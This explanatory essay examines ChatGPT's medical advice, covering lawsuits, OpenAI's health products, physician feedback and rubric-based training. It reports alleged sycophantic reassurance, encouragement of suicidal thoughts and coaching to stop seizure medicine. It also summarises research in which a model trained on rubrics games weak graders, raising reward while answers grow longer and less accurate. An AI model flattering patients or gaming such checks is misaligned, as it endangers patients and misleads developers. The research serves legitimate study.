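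The man was poisoned, but ChatGPT's exact words to him are unknown because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for a question the man hadn't meant to ask. The case illustrates the danger of an underspecified request, but it can't show whether RLHF made ChatGPT less likely to ask for clarification.

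Lawsuits over medical advice followed in 2026. In July, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

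Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* quotes one reply he reportedly received: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT reassured a religious man in religious terms when he needed a doctor. That looks like sycophancy, but a single line doesn't show what he had told ChatGPT or what else it advised.

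In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Hill, 2026) dates her death to February. Another suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

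These claims are allegations, and a complaint contains the parts of a conversation that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. To prove that ChatGPT caused harm in the epilepsy case, the parents would have to show what it wrote, that their daughter followed it, and that she wouldn't have stopped the medicine anyway. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. A court may have to decide how much that warning counts if ChatGPT then writes a user a personal schedule for stopping a medicine.

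OpenAI has answered one of the lawsuits over suicides in more detail. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

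Both accounts could be partly right, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give dangerous replies in between. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. This is stronger evidence of a general weakness than either side's account of one conversation. The sycophantic update of late April 2025 can't have caused this death, which happened about two weeks earlier.

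Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or severe psychological harm. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims.

None of these cases shows how common such harm is. If 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health and it seriously harms one in a million of them, that is 200 people a week. That could produce many news reports, yet the harm would be far too rare for any of the trials above to detect. Court records can't show whether ChatGPT helps more people than it harms either, because people it persuaded to see a doctor in time have no reason to sue. Science News reported that ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, named the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, but this expert warning doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

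### OpenAI's health features and their terms

OpenAI expanded its health products while these disputes continued. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that the product should support medical care and not replace it, and that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Users could connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. In July, the week that Winters sued, OpenAI began to offer a dedicated space called Health in ChatGPT, where users can share medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

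Giving the model access to patients' records could fix some of the omissions seen in the Oxford trial. For example, a man who forgets to mention that he takes warfarin may have it listed in his file. But the records won't include a symptom that began this morning, so the model would still have to ask about new symptoms.

OpenAI also said at the January launch that it would not use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its foundation models. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents those models from learning from what patients report after following the advice. OpenAI would have to get medical feedback for training from other sources, such as physicians or patients who agree to provide it.

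## Experiments that change the feedback for medical use

OpenAI has since dropped part of its promise not to train on health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI executives said conversations using a person's connected medical records would not train its models, whatever settings the person chose. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reported that by 7 December OpenAI could train on these conversations unless the user switched this off. The change gives OpenAI more medical conversations to learn from, but patients' reactions remain a poor guide to whether the advice was right. Better feedback has to come from people who can recognise a bad answer, or from a score that reflects their knowledge.

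### Physicians as raters

OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times by January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June. That is about 20 times the number of rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model, though a review isn't the same as a ranking. The cost of experts' time evidently hasn't stopped OpenAI from using them on a large scale.

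How physicians' reviews enter training is much less clear. In January, when it introduced its products for hospitals, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the feedback had "directly informed model training". In June it said that the feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria, which researchers use to measure answers. Both statements would be true whether physicians' ratings trained a reward model or researchers only read the results and then chose different training data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes possible roles for medical experts at every stage, from checking the original training text to judging answers and writing prompts, and OpenAI's wording fits several of them.

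OpenAI also compared its models with physicians, who wrote answers to representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model released in May 2026, above those from both physicians and older models. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for missing context. This comparison is more demanding than the one with volunteers on Reddit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of physicians' feedback, because GPT-5.5 Instant differs from the older models in many other ways.

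### How often physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and if they had done so at random, they would have disagreed in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

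Removing the judgements of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusual graders weren't the cause. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain.

Physicians' feedback is thus least consistent on underspecified requests, which RLHF already handles badly. Two doctors may agree on how to treat a man who takes warfarin but disagree on whether a reply that never asks about his medicines is acceptable. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variation may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently.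 More raters per answer would average out that inconsistency but wouldn't resolve real differences of opinion.

High agreement can be misleading too. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians agreed on 93.7% of criteria when asked whether there was anything wrong with them. Another physician had already selected and edited the criteria, and the reviewers approved nearly all of them. If each reviewer approves about 96.8% of criteria, chance alone produces agreement of

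$$0.968^2 + 0.032^2 \approx 0.938.$$

The figure therefore supports the quality of the edited criteria, but it says almost nothing about whether physicians would agree when judging independently.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Rubrics such as HealthBench's give serious faults more weight, which rankings can't do, and they can be used to reward a model in training as well as to test it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way in medicine and science. A language model checked each answer against criteria written for that prompt. The resulting models scored higher on HealthBench than models trained on a single overall rating from an AI judge.

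Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns points for including what it should and for leaving out what it shouldn't. The invented rubric for the feverish baby had weights of 10, 5, 3, 2 and −8, which add up to 28 if the minus sign is ignored. Reply B, which told the parent in plain language to see a doctor and gave no dose, earns (10 + 2 + 8)/28 = 71%. Reply A, which gave a dose and a list of warning signs, earns (3 + 2)/28 = 18%. Training on groups of answers, as in DeepSeek's method, would make replies like B more common. But an empty reply would earn 8/28 = 29%, more than Reply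 A, because it contains no dose.

Some researchers train directly on physicians' criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 HealthBench conversations to train open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the remaining 1,000 to test them. Because the test uses the same style of rubric as the training, higher scores don't measure whether the answers also improved in ways that such rubrics leave out.

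### Higher scores without better answers

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts, using automatically generated rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded one copy during training, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded another. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers, and the researchers counted credit as incorrect if all three rejected it.

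With the weaker grader, the share of newly earned credits that were incorrect rose from 39% to 65% during training. The training reward kept rising while the three checkers' scores levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, which it hadn't trained on, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, 15% to 21% of new credits were incorrect, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

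Graders often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required a reply to advise stopping a drug and seeing an allergist, a grader might accept a reply that advised only stopping the drug. Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted answers that were on topic but never made the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, *vacuous credit*, in which a grader rewards information or actions that the answer doesn't contain. Its remedy is to check explicitly that the required content is present and to change the rubrics during training. On medical tasks, this worked better than training with fixed rubrics.

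A better grader doesn't help if the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the model trained with the stronger grader with the original. Given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings changed as follows:

| Quality, on a seven-point scale | Change after training |
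|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to accuracy or to things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more wrong ones. Even a checklist whose items are all medically sound can therefore encourage long answers, as lay labelers' preferences did.

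HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less one-sided, with 76% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on accuracy and avoidance, but Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern there. The rising HealthBench score of the model trained with the stronger grader is therefore weak evidence that its advice got better. The evidence that its advice got worse is also weak, because AI models made all these judgements and each version was trained only once. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong AI judges came close to individual physicians' level of agreement but seldom declined to judge an answer.

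Developers can at least detect some of this gaming early. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric $C$ in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without it:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the model behaves more as if it had the rubric even when it doesn't. With the weak grader, $\Delta$ stopped improving at about the time the checkers' scores did, while the training reward gave no sign that anything was wrong. A developer could stop training at that point without paying for stronger graders, but this wouldn't reveal what the rubric had left out.

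If OpenAI trains on its physicians' criteria, its own health scores could have the same weakness. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president of health products, told reporters in July that the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided recommending it needlessly 99% of the time. These figures came from OpenAI's evaluations, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the independent test of ChatGPT Health, the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Both sets of results could be right because the models and cases differ, but only tests that OpenAI didn't design can show how far the improvement extends.

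### Training on simulated consultations

Rubrics and expert rankings still usually score one reply, which undervalues questions whose benefit comes later. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system based on Gemini models rather than ChatGPT, was built to take a patient's history before giving advice. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on simulated conversations between doctors and patients, along with some real ones and other medical tasks. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preferences from people and language models.

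Fine-tuning on consultations can help even if the later rewards still favour immediate advice, because the model starts out more likely to ask questions. In the earlier headache example, the probability of the clarifying question fell from 10% to 7%. If fine-tuning had first raised it to 50%, with 40% for direct advice and 10% for the vague hedge, the same rewards would have reduced it to 31%.

AMIE also splits its work between two parts while it runs. One talks to the patient, planning, drafting and revising each reply. The other searches 627 clinical guidelines, writes four draft treatment plans and merges them into one.

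Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients by text chat, going through every case once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. The physicians could consult the same guidelines. Three specialists then rated each consultation and plan:

| Share of cases rated favourably, AMIE and physicians | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
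|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95%, 72% | 96%, 80% | 98%, 81% |
| Treatment appropriate | 87%, 66% | 90%, 62% | 94%, 71% |
| Treatment precise enough | 96%, 62% | 95%, 65% | 95%, 67% |

AMIE and the physicians were about equal on some measures. At the third visit, AMIE avoided inappropriate tests in 88% of cases and the physicians in 90%. Both the specialists and the actors preferred AMIE to the physicians more often than the reverse, although about half of the comparisons were ties. This is limited evidence that lay people and experts agree, because the actors didn't judge medical knowledge or prognosis, where a lay rater is most likely to be wrong.

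These are large differences, but the conditions favoured AMIE. The case writers based each scenario on guidelines in the collection that AMIE searched. Those guidelines came from British organisations, while the physicians practised in Canada and India. The physicians also had to type their plans as free text, whereas a hospital's ordering system often fills in standard doses. The patients were actors following scripts, so the study couldn't show whether the advice would improve or worsen a patient's health. Liévin and colleagues say that AMIE isn't ready for use with real patients.

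The trial also can't show how much the special training contributed, since it tested only one version of AMIE. The researchers examined this separately in conversations where AI models played the patients and did the grading. AMIE's step-by-step procedure substantially improved its history-taking, but it brought little or no improvement to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liévin and colleagues concluded that better general models may make some of the special training and structure unnecessary. CollabLLM, which rewarded replies for their later effects, tests the reward itself more directly, though not in medicine.

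### Retrieval and clinician approval

Developers can also add safeguards around the model without changing its training. One is *retrieval*, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for hospitals, retrieves medical studies and guidelines and cites them so that clinicians can check the sources.

Liévin and colleagues used 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines to measure the effect of access to drug reference works. Access raised AMIE's accuracy from 52.8% to 73.8% on the easier questions and from 50.6% to 57.9% on the harder ones. Physicians improved by similar amounts. The gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers had selected questions that Gemini could answer only with the reference text.

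Retrieval can supply a missing fact or correct an outdated one, but it can't supply a symptom that the patient hasn't mentioned. It also doesn't change how the model tends to respond. The models in the Tylenol experiment already had the relevant fact, so a document stating it might not have been enough to change their answers.

A clinician who approves each answer can stop a dangerous one before it reaches a patient. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a serious error. If the clinician catches 70% of these, 3% of answers reach patients with an error. If the clinician tends to make the same mistakes as the model and catches only 30%, 7% do. Seugling describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that argues that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add to each other instead of cancelling out.

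Omissions are particularly hard for the clinician to catch. Approval also doesn't change the model, which will repeat the same mistake unless the developer uses the clinician's correction in training. OpenAI says it doesn't train on content hospitals share with ChatGPT for Healthcare. Most people who ask ChatGPT about their health have no clinician checking the reply.

### The comparison that would settle it

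None of these experiments shows whether clinical feedback is better for patients than lay feedback. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with an AI judge's overall ratings, Mahmoud and colleagues compared two AI graders, and Liévin and colleagues compared a finished system with doctors. A direct test would train two copies of one supervised model, one on lay people's rankings of answers to medical questions and the other on clinicians' rankings of the same answers. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of rankings and the KL penalty. Researchers would then randomly assign patients to one of the two models and compare the patients' outcomes.

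Such a trial would have to be large if it measured recovery. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Researchers would need about 10,800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% at the usual level of statistical significance, and more if each clinician treated many patients. A trial like the Oxford one could be much smaller. Detecting a rise from 44% to 54% in the share of people who choose the right course of action would take about 390 participants per group, if each worked through one case.
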